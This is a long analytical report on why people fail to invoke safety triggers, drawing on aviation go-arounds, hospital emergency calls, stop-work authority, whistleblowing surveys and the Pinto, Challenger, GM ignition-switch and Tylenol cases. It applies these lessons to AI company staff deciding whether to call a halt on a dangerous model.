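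Hospital staff can fail to call the emergency team in two ways, which need different remedies. If nobody measures a patient's blood pressure for hours, nobody knows that it has crossed the limit, and more frequent checks or better monitoring would help. If a nurse sees the reading but rings the ward doctor instead, better monitoring would not help, because she already knows the limit has been crossed. A low call rate does not show which failure occurred. An AI company whose staff went a year without invoking a commitment would similarly struggle to know whether its tests had missed the capability or its staff had seen it and kept quiet.

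*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reviews research on assertiveness in aviation and health care, and notes that willingness to speak up depends on the listener, the climate of the group and the organisation's policies as well as the speaker's character. Assertiveness training has made aircrew readier to challenge superiors during exercises, but the wider training programmes it belongs to have not been found to improve safety. A hospital that trains its nurses to speak up without changing how its senior doctors respond may therefore gain little.

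### Crews that stop work every week

Many dangerous industries now have stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job for safety. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a United Steelworkers union guide, defines it as a right to stop unsafe work and processes until someone has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The guide's model is a procedure the union and management developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

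These schemes are much harder to assess than the go-around rule. An aircraft's recorder captures every unstable approach, including those the crew ignored, but building sites and oil rigs have no record of the hazards that workers noticed and left alone. Researchers therefore have to interview workers or watch them.

Havinga and colleagues studied how often repair crews at a water company stopped work. During three months of fieldwork, the lead researcher rode with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes, working either alone or in pairs with an excavator. He counted a stop whenever a crew left a job, or considered leaving it, instead of finishing it then with the people originally assigned. By this broad definition, more than half of the days he observed included at least one stop. Operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

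The crews rarely thought of stopping work as a safety decision. They stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, because the job would outlast the shift, or because it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Stopping was a step towards getting the job done well. They nearly always stopped their own work, and they handed the job back to a dispatcher who had half expected its return.

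Written triggers played a much smaller part. Crews had to complete a checklist before certain hazardous tasks. If they could not meet every requirement, they had to cancel the work unless they had special permission to go ahead. In all but one of the crews, operators said that at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible to meet. Some ticked it anyway, some left it blank and some marked it with a cross, but they all then did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would face the same impossible item, so cancelling would make nobody safer.

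The researcher saw only one work stoppage that matched a checklist requirement. An operator realized that his job was inside a railway corridor and phoned his supervisor to say he needed a rail observer. He had not opened the checklist, but he knew the rule, and unlike the impossible items on the list, the rule required something the company could arrange. If an AI safety framework demands safeguards that no company can yet provide, staff may likewise treat the whole requirement as a formality, including the parts they could meet.

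Crews found stopping easier because others took them seriously and did not ask them to justify it. "Stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things," one operator said. Crews were less willing to stop when customers had no water, they had already dug a hole, or no other crew was free. At the most remote depot, workers often heard what had happened to the jobs they gave up and spoke more about the burden on colleagues.

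An earlier study by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) names that burden in its title, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. Workers in their focus groups worried about others' reactions, their own credibility and their job security. A formal policy helped some of them because they could cite it as their reason for stopping. Greenshields (2017) was more pessimistic in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*. After interviewing six experienced employees, he concluded that the schemes do not operate as companies advertise.

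The water company's high rate of stopping is therefore weak evidence that workers will use formal authority against a colleague. Most of the stops were more like an engineer asking for a larger computer than an evaluator blocking a launch. But the study does show that stopping was ordinary because crews could send the work elsewhere and giving it up did not count as failure. An AI company could create similar conditions by keeping an older model or a restricted release ready, so that anyone who calls for a delay can also propose another way to serve customers.

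### Making the call automatic or blameless

The go-around rule is already compulsory, so making a call compulsory on paper is clearly not enough. Airlines can go further and have a machine make the call. Blajev and Curtis thought that automated warnings of an unstable approach could be the single most effective remedy. They compared these with terrain warnings, which repeat until the danger has passed and which crews respond to quickly and predictably. An automated warning is a statement of fact, so a junior pilot does not have to challenge a captain's judgment. This is a good argument, but it relies on an analogy, and a count of go-arounds before and after an airline installed the system would be stronger evidence.

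Automation also leaves the final decision with the crew. On a ward, a monitor could go further by paging the emergency team directly, whether or not the nurse wanted to call. But it would also page the team whenever a sensor came loose, and staff who attend many false alarms may start to ignore the pages.

An easier method is to require someone to speak every time. Under many airline procedures, the monitoring pilot speaks only if something is wrong, so silence can mean that the approach is stable, that she missed the problem or that she did not dare mention it. Blajev and Curtis proposed a call at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet whether or not anything is wrong. At 300 feet, the monitoring pilot would say either "stabilized" or "go around", and the other pilot would have to reply that he was continuing or going around. An AI company could similarly require its evaluators to state on each test date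 whether the evidence rules out the danger, so that nobody mistakes their silence for a clean result.

Many organisations also promise not to blame the person who makes the call. The UK CAA wants airlines to assure crews that they will never be penalised for going around. Gronlund's *Go-Around Compliance Project* describes a project that began in 2015 at Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, and included a no-fault policy. Porter combined the policy with flight-data monitoring and a new procedure for the last 1,000 feet, where its pilots had relied on a silent check. NDSC's safety talk *Stop Work Authority* (2026) tells workers on the ground "You cannot be wrong" to address their fear of being mistaken.

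Protection from blame seems necessary, but the pilot survey suggests that it does little on its own. Almost no pilots expected a reprimand for going around, yet the industry's go-around rate was still about 3 percent. Reprimands for landing also seem to make little difference, because pilots who had landed were about as likely as those who had gone around to report that their company issued such reprimands.

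Experts disagree about whether to punish people who ignore a trigger. AIN attributes most unstable landings to deliberate noncompliance, poor teamwork or a failure of leadership. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers follow up every such landing without punishment and set targets for compliance. Airlines can be lenient and still find out what happened, because the flight recorder captures it. An AI company that relies on staff to report a crossed threshold has more reason to be lenient with evaluators who report late, since punishing them might discourage others from reporting at all. That reason does not apply to a chief executive who overrides a clear report.

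### How an AI halt differs

The table compares the three workplace triggers with a call to halt an AI model.

| | Unstable approach | Ward emergency call | Stop-work authority | Halt of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Instrument readings at a set height | Vital signs beyond a stated limit | Often the worker's own judgment | Test results that experts may interpret differently |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Days or weeks |
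| Whom the caller contradicts | The other pilot, perhaps a captain | The treating doctor | A supervisor, a crewmate or nobody | Senior colleagues, perhaps the chief executive |
| Cost of a false alarm | A short delay, fuel and a small risk | The team's time | A delayed job and a second visit | Possibly months of delay and hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Blame afterwards | Rare for going around | Depends on the listener | Little at the water company, feared elsewhere | Company promises, with few cases to test them |

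A pilot who goes around usually lands at the same airport a few minutes later. Someone who invokes a commitment at an AI company may be asking colleagues to give up a launch date, with no assurance that the model will ever pass. Crews rarely comply even though their limits are clear and going around is a minor disruption, so there is little reason to expect better compliance at AI companies, where the limits are vaguer and the disruption is much greater. Unlike a pilot at 500 feet, however, an evaluator has days to check her results and find an ally.

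A nurse who calls an emergency team brings help for a patient whom everyone wants to save, so the treating doctor may lose some pride but gains expert colleagues. A call to halt a model takes something away from the people who built it, and those who would benefit are mostly strangers. Stop-work authority comes closest to an AI halt when a worker shuts down a running industrial process on which a whole site depends. The stops that researchers have observed were much smaller, and the work could pass to a better-equipped crew, which an AI company does not have when it finds that a model is too dangerous to train.

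A rare trigger could be easier or harder to act on. Pilots grow used to unstable approaches because they meet so many, while a halt that comes up once in several years may get a board's full attention. But the water crews were at ease with stopping because they did it every week, and new operators learned from older ones when to give up a job. Staff at an AI company may face their first real decision about a halt without ever having seen anyone make one. Rehearsals could give them some of that experience.

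## Surveys and fraud data: who reports, and what happens to them

Pilots and nurses act on limits that someone else wrote. Most employees who worry about something at work have no such limit to cite and must decide for themselves whether to raise it. Researchers have studied these decisions by interviewing people who kept quiet, surveying people who saw misconduct, and tracing how large frauds came to light.

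### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. Some could discuss a particular task but not a wider problem with the organisation. An AI evaluator like them might report a faulty test but keep her doubts about the launch to herself.

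Employees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent) and problems with how the organisation worked (35 percent). Fewer kept quiet about disagreements with company decisions (22.5 percent) or concerns about ethics and fairness (20 percent). Much of what they held back was therefore ordinary criticism that involved no wrongdoing.

Fear of punishment was mentioned by 22.5 percent as a reason for staying silent. More of them feared a label such as "troublemaker" (30 percent) or damage to relationships they relied on (27.5 percent), and 25 percent thought speaking up would change nothing. Milliken and colleagues suggested that a label could do harm without any formal penalty, because coworkers stop trusting the person and leave her out of discussions, she can no longer get the help she needs, and her work suffers. A company's promise not to retaliate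 does little to prevent this, since it can happen without a manager ordering it.

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Because these employees knew that others were worried too, their situation was closer to the volunteer's dilemma than to pluralistic ignorance. The sample was small, and people volunteered knowing what the study was about, so the 85 percent is a poor estimate for workers in general. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more useful.

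Some employees keep quiet without weighing the consequences each time. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. Its interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs held back even suggestions meant to help the company. A blog summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of them: a boss will take criticism of current practice personally, employees need solid data or a solution before speaking, they should not go over the boss's head, they should not embarrass the boss, and speaking up will hurt their careers. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes a passage from the research explaining that, to people who hold these beliefs, "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

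The belief about solid data conflicts with a rule-out standard, under which doubt is enough. An evaluator may know what the framework requires and still feel that she shouldn't trouble senior colleagues with a doubt. Routine written judgments from every evaluator would help here too, because she would no longer have to decide whether expressing doubt is appropriate.

### Intending to report and reporting

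About nine in ten employees say they would report unethical behaviour, but only 40 percent of those who knew of some did so, according to Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, an analysis by the polling company Gallup. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) puts the share who reported higher, at half, using 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, which were not a random sample. The *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit, found that 69 percent of US employees who saw misconduct said they had reported it. These reporting rates are all far above the 9 percent who reported the experimenter in the sensory-deprivation study, though they rely on people's own accounts.

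*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to compare how closely various factors were related to intended and to actual whistleblowing. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did. The paper did not measure how many people fail to carry out their intentions.

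The setting seemed to be the best predictor of retaliation, which is a reason to work on how managers and colleagues respond. This fits the experiments in which having an ally affected behaviour more than personality did. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes a study by David Mayer and colleagues in which employees were significantly less likely to say they would report if either their supervisor or their co-workers seemed unethical. One honest manager may therefore not be enough support for a caller whose team wants to launch.

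The meta-analysis had to compare studies with different designs, and for several factors it had data only on intentions or only on actions. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) covered both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company, and Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it. The others said how likely they would be to report one.

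People who had faced a real decision were about 8 percentage points less likely to report for each extra point of fear on a five-point scale. Among those who only imagined the decision, each extra point lowered their answer by just 2 percent of the scale. Oelrich concluded that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since real decisions could only be yes or no while imagined ones could fall in between. When Oelrich kept only the imagined answers at the two extremes, fear had nearly the same effect in both groups.

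Formal measures against misconduct, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, were also associated with more reporting. With each additional measure, the chance of a real report rose by about 15 percentage points. Companies that adopt such measures may also have better managers, which could explain some of the increase.

It is less clear whether senior people find it easier to speak. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Morrison, See and Pan, which found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. But Oelrich found no significant effect of rank on reporting. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43 percent of board members said they had withheld a concern about misconduct in the past two years, compared with 19 percent of employees. Board members may learn of more misconduct, so this does not show that they are more reluctant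 to speak. But it suggests that a senior title will not be enough to make the caller speak.

### How 216 corporate frauds came to light

Surveys depend on what people choose to tell researchers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) instead used public records of alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and were left with 216 cases. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem.

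They credited each exposure only to whoever started it. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the vice-president whom the press called the whistleblower. In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own board or managers revealed the fraud. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements.

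| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
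| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but only 12 percent of all 216. Dyck and colleagues observed that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Most of those who knew therefore either said nothing or tried to expose the fraud and failed. The count may be slightly low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist who then received the credit.

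Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, together exposed 17 percent of the frauds, less than their official duties would suggest. Industry regulators exposed nearly twice as many as the SEC, perhaps because they came across relevant information in their normal work. An AI company's evaluators have the same advantage, since they see the test results without having to investigate anyone.

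### What happened to the people who spoke

Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases of employee whistleblowing in detail. In 10 of them the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 named employees, 14 (82 percent) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 96 percent.

George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, is probably the closest of them to an AI evaluator, because his case concerned operational safety. He appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine and apparently received a payment to leave, but his co-workers shunned him. He said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

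Auditors also suffered for speaking up. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. Journalists did better. Three years after breaking such a story, 6 percent had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26 percent of similar colleagues. The journalists did not work for the companies they exposed, and their employers wanted the story.

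These figures leave out people whose managers listened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 employees raise a serious concern and managers quietly fix the problem in 80 cases. The other 20 go public, and 16 of them lose their jobs. A study of the public cases would find that 80 percent lost their jobs, although the rate among everyone who spoke up was 16 percent. But Dyck and colleagues pointed to a bias in the other direction. People tend to speak up when they expect to gain more than they lose, so those who stayed silent may have had even more to fear.

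Surveys include people whose cases never became public. ECI (2023) found that 46 percent of employees worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. Jaeger, writing for the legal news site JD Supra, notes that the figure in ECI's 2020 report was the same. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 people in which a quarter knew of misconduct. If that share holds for employees generally, half of those who know report it, and 46 percent of those who report it say they suffered retaliation, then about 58 in every 1,000 employees would believe they had suffered for reporting. That is enough for many others to hear about it. Several of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to someone else.

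The American figures have risen much more steeply. ECI put retaliation at 22 percent in 2013, 44 percent in its 2018 release, and 79 percent for 2020, the last as quoted in *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a brief from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics. But ECI changed its questions about retaliation, and says it has no comparable global figures from before 2020, so the new wording may explain much of the apparent rise.

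ECI also measures retaliation as employees perceive it (*The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace*, 2021). Someone who misses a promotion after making a report may blame the report when there was another reason. Another person may never learn that a manager held a report against her. Nobody knows which mistake is more common, so the 46 percent is better evidence of what employees believe than of what their managers did. What employees believe may matter just as much to a colleague deciding whether to speak up.

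### Paying people to report

Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These *qui tam* cases brought in more than $9 billion between 1996 and 2005, according to *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. Rewards are most likely in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care, so Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in health care (41 percent) but only 19 of 135 elsewhere (14 percent).

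They considered whether regulation or flatter hierarchies could explain the difference. Employees in regulated industries were no more likely to expose fraud in general. Companies with flatter hierarchies did have more employee whistleblowers, but the health care effect was just as strong after allowing for this. Still, the comparison is based on only 17 health care cases. If someone else had exposed two of the seven frauds that employees revealed, employees' share would have been 29 percent.

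Critics worry that rewards encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues found that 37 percent of shareholder lawsuits in health care ended in dismissal or a small settlement, compared with 58 percent in other industries. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it counts shareholder lawsuits rather than mistaken complaints by employees.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported corporate fraud from dismissal, but the protection had no visible effect. Employees' share of exposures fell from 18 to 13 percent, mostly because exposures by auditors surged. Excluding auditors, the employees' share fell from 20 to 17 percent, and the later figure is based on just five cases. Dyck and colleagues suggested that protecting someone's current job does little about ostracism or lost promotions, and does not help if the company goes bankrupt. Laws that protect AI staff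 from dismissal could have the same weakness.

In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, with ten witnesses and a call that is sure to succeed, a reward covering half of each caller's loss would cut the chance that nobody calls from 17 to 8 percent. But rewards suit fraud better than AI thresholds. The government pays fraud whistleblowers out of the money it recovers, after a settlement or a judgment. Halting a model recovers no money, and the model may never be shown to have been dangerous, so a bonus for declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would also reward false alarms. An AI company could more safely reduce what people lose by reporting, for example by paying evaluators in cash instead of shares.

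### Reporting a crime and calling a trigger

Most of this evidence is about misconduct, but an AI company may break no law when its model crosses a threshold. The evaluator who says the model has crossed it is making a judgment about future harm, and well-informed colleagues may disagree with her. Even with misconduct, the line between a justified report and an exaggerated one is often "thin and fuzzy", according to *The Sound of Silence*, a review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada. The review therefore assumed that all the complaints were warranted, which nobody could assume about calls to stop an AI model.

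An evaluator also lacks some of the motives that lead people to report crimes. In 6 of the 17 cases with a named employee, Dyck and colleagues thought the whistleblower may have wanted to avoid legal liability, and 5 involved a lawsuit with a possible reward. An evaluator who stays silent about an ambiguous test score usually doesn't risk prosecution or give up a reward.

In other ways a call should be easier. The evaluator accuses nobody of dishonesty, and if the framework names her as the caller, she is doing what the company asked. Her colleagues can accept the call without admitting they did anything wrong. In the survey question closest to her position, ECI's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023) found that just over half of employees worldwide think they can question management's decisions without retaliation. The rest either disagree or are neutral, so this does not mean that nearly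 half expect retaliation.

A caller who is punished may find it harder to prove retaliation than someone who reported a fraud would. A manager who gives her a poor review for raising a false alarm may sincerely believe that she misjudged the evidence. To show that the review was retaliation, she might have to reopen the technical argument behind the dispute. A precise threshold would help, because she could show that she had applied the company's own rule.

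## Recall and launch decisions: case reports and statistics

Surveys count the people who spoke up but seldom record the meeting in which someone lost the argument. After a disaster, investigators can sometimes reconstruct such a meeting from testimony and old memos. The table lists three warnings that failed to stop a product or a launch and one that succeeded.

| | Ford Pinto, 1973–75 | Challenger, 1986 | GM ignition switch, 2004–14 | Tylenol, 1982 |
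|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Frequent reports or a traceable cause | Rocket seals colder than on any earlier flight | A defect related to safety | No written trigger, but several deaths |
| Who saw it | The recall coordinator | The contractor's engineers | Engineers, customers and reporters | A medical examiner, then the press |
| Who had to be overruled | His department, himself included | The contractor's managers and NASA, their customer | Committees that saw no safety issue | The FBI and the drug regulator |
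| What was said | Other small cars were nearly as bad | Prove that it will fail | No fix made business sense | A recall would encourage the poisoner |
| What followed | A recall in 1978 | A launch that killed seven | A recall in 2014, after at least 15 deaths | A full recall within a week |

### Voting against a Pinto recall

Dennis Gioia became Ford's field recall coordinator in the summer of 1973, a year after leaving business school, where he had attacked companies for their indifference to society. He tracked reports of dangerous faults and made the first recommendation on whether to recall a car. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992) describes how he twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind.

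Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43, and wanted it to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Ford was already making the production tools by the time crash tests showed that the fuel tank was weak. The tank failed in 8 of the 11 cars tested, and the other three had modifications to protect it. One possible change would have cost $11 a car.

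An internal memo put the cost of fixing 12.5 million cars and trucks with similar tanks at $137 million and the benefit at $49.5 million. It counted each of 180 expected deaths as a loss of $200,000, a figure from the federal safety regulator. That figure was contestable, and with the memo's other numbers unchanged, the benefit would have matched the cost at about $690,000 per death.

The memo that made the case notorious does not explain Gioia's votes, because journalists revealed it in 1976, after he had left Ford. His department also did not know about the crash tests at the first vote. He looked for faults that occurred often or had a directly traceable cause, but only a few reports of burning Pintos arrived, and no particular part seemed to have failed. A colleague also told him there was only time to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones." Gioia was overseeing about 100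 recalls at the time, more than half of them for safety.

Photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died disturbed Gioia, but he filed them without marking the case as special. Then he saw a burnt Pinto at a company depot and was so revolted that he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues, who had not shared the experience, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

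The department reconsidered after learning of the crash tests, which were stronger evidence of danger. Its members compared the Pinto with competing small cars and found that it was the worst, but not by much. This made the danger seem normal, and they decided that they could hardly justify recalling a car so similar to others on the market. Gioia again voted with them.

Gioia had not designed the Pinto, so escalation of commitment does not easily explain his votes. He also does not seem to have privately believed that the car was especially dangerous, since he drove one himself and later sold it to his sister. He blamed what psychologists call a script, a learned routine for recognising a situation and responding to it. He used his script to judge which reports mattered. It included no ethical questions, and months of suppressing his feelings about accidents had made emotional detachment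 part of it.

This account rests on Gioia's memory of events nearly twenty years earlier, and he admitted it might be self-serving. But it describes a danger that a promise to protect callers would not address, because he never felt he had a call to make. Gioia doubted that a code of ethics would have helped. He preferred training that interrupts a familiar routine with an unexpected case, so that people learn when to stop and think. He offered no test of whether this works.

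Ford recalled the 1971–76 Pintos in 1978, after a critical magazine article, a large jury award to a burn victim and the regulator's formal finding that the car was defective. That August, three teenagers died when a van hit their Pinto in Indiana. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, and the jury acquitted the company.

### Challenger and the limit of 53 degrees

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and cold makes rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to stuffing a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier flight, when the seals were at 53°F, more soot than usual had escaped past the first ring. In a telephone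 conference that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the main participants. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall center, had said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said NASA might have to wait until April if it accepted the rule.

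Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went back over their sketches and photographs until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody answered. Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff the next day, and all seven people aboard died.

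Because Hardy would not overrule the contractor, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate NASA, a major customer. An outside evaluator who depends on an AI company for contracts could have a formal veto and find it just as hard to use.

That evening, what this report calls a rule-out standard also became a demand for proof of danger. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready. Lund testified that his team instead slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they could not do. He realised only days later that the roles had switched.

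The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he had none, and someone pointed out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. He replied that the colder flight had produced much more. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that even a perfect forecast could not have met the managers' demand for proof that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

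Some of NASA's other decisions that day suggest that a written limit can prompt people to act on a problem or report it. Managers had already called off a launch on January 27 because of crosswinds. Late that night, Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, because the weather at sea, where ships would retrieve the boosters, was outside a written advisory limit. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the seal problem broke no launch rule and that his level of management had resolved it. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of one booster and did not report it, because no rule covered surface temperature.

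Even so, a trigger gives senior officials little protection if a project manager can waive it alone and without their knowledge. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters because of damaged seals, and Mulloy then waived it for six consecutive flights. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to his office.

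Four senior officials said they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and the launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. They had an obvious reason to say so afterwards, but the Commission also considered it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the decision followed the organisation's accepted rules, contrary to the usual story of reckless managers. Parts of the testimony support her. NASA had held every scheduled review, Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, and Hardy remembered the argument as similar to those before earlier flights. The reversed burden of proof is hard to reconcile with her account, because Boisjoly and Lund both described it as a departure from normal practice. But if she is mostly right, threatening managers with punishment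 for breaking rules would have changed little, because they did not think they were breaking any. A better remedy would have been a rule that sent any unresolved objection from engineers to the person with final authority over the launch.

### The ignition switch that was not a safety issue

In the early 2000s, General Motors fitted some of its small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If a driver's knee moved the key out of the running position, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags no longer worked. GM admitted the main facts to the Justice Department (2015) in an agreement that deferred its prosecution.

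The grounds for acting were easy to see at GM. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly found that the ignition switch did not meet GM's specification, but the engineer in charge, "tired of the switch from hell," approved it. Customers complained of stalls almost immediately. In June 2005, two safety executives drove a Chevrolet Cobalt and confirmed that they could switch it off with a knee. GM then told reporters that this was not a safety concern.

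That classification kept the switch from advancing through GM's formal recall process. Investigators presented a suspected safety defect at a weekly meeting. If it passed, two groups examined it, and three vice-presidents made the final decision, typically about a week later. The switch came before the meeting in the summer of 2005, and those present decided that it was not a safety problem. Many engineers believed that a driver whose car stalled could steer it to the side of the road.

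Proposals to change the switch or the key in new cars went through other committees, which gave more weight to cost. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM had hired to investigate, describes how engineers prepared presentations for two of these committees in March 2005. One committee had members who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that they could recognise effects on other systems. The presentation for that committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that the engineers had not understood that a stalled car's airbags would fail.

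GM closed that inquiry because no fix offered "an acceptable business case." The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance did not know about the airbags, but he thought the sudden loss of power steering and brakes was dangerous enough to justify a fix at any cost. He was right on the evidence he had, but his colleagues overruled him and also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

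Valukas wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees," according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Employees told him about the "GM nod," in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves without doing anything. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* also describes a "GM salute," in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people. Agreement therefore didn't show that anyone had taken responsibility. A committee that approves a halt to an AI model could fail in the same way unless it specifies who will pause the training run and by what hour.

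Misunderstanding caused only part of the delay. In 2005, a senior manager left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a better one for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators therefore could not understand why older cars had so many more airbag failures than newer ones with apparently the same switch. They learned why in 2013, after a plaintiff's expert took the switches apart.

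By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags, yet the company waited about 20 more months before recalling any cars. The staff handling the problem kept it outside the normal recall process while they prepared answers for the regulator, the press and customers. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five working days of determining that one existed, so it could delay the deadline by delaying the determination. An AI safety framework has the same weakness if safeguards become compulsory only when the company formally declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Requiring a decision within a fixed time after the first credible warning would leave less room for delay.

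GM began the recall in February 2014, dismissed 15 employees that June and later paid $900 million in the criminal case. It acknowledged 15 deaths linked to the switch, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reported at least 124. According to General Motors, Valukas confirmed that its chief executive, Mary Barra, did not know about the problem until after the decision to recall. At NASA, too, the warning did not reach the people with the most authority to act on it.

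Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and had access to executives' hard drives. But GM had commissioned his report, and he later signed its agreement with prosecutors as one of its lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had interviewed nobody about the choice of switch in 2001. It also noted that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, which makes it harder to accept that GM's engineers did not know it was dangerous. GM's admissions to prosecutors are firmer evidence because some, such as the admission that "stall" was deliberately omitted, were against its interest.

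### Why the Tylenol recall was easier

On the morning of September 30, 1982, a Chicago reporter told the health care company Johnson & Johnson that people had died after taking Tylenol, its best-selling painkiller. Someone had put cyanide in the capsules, which killed seven people. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), published in *Fortune* magazine that November, reconstructs the company's response.

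Tylenol provided an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the company's profits. The chairman, James Burke, sent an executive by helicopter to the subsidiary that made Tylenol and soon took charge of the crisis himself. The company first moved to recall the two production lots connected with the deaths. The lots came from different factories, in Pennsylvania and Texas, which convinced the company that someone had tampered with the bottles after they left the factories.

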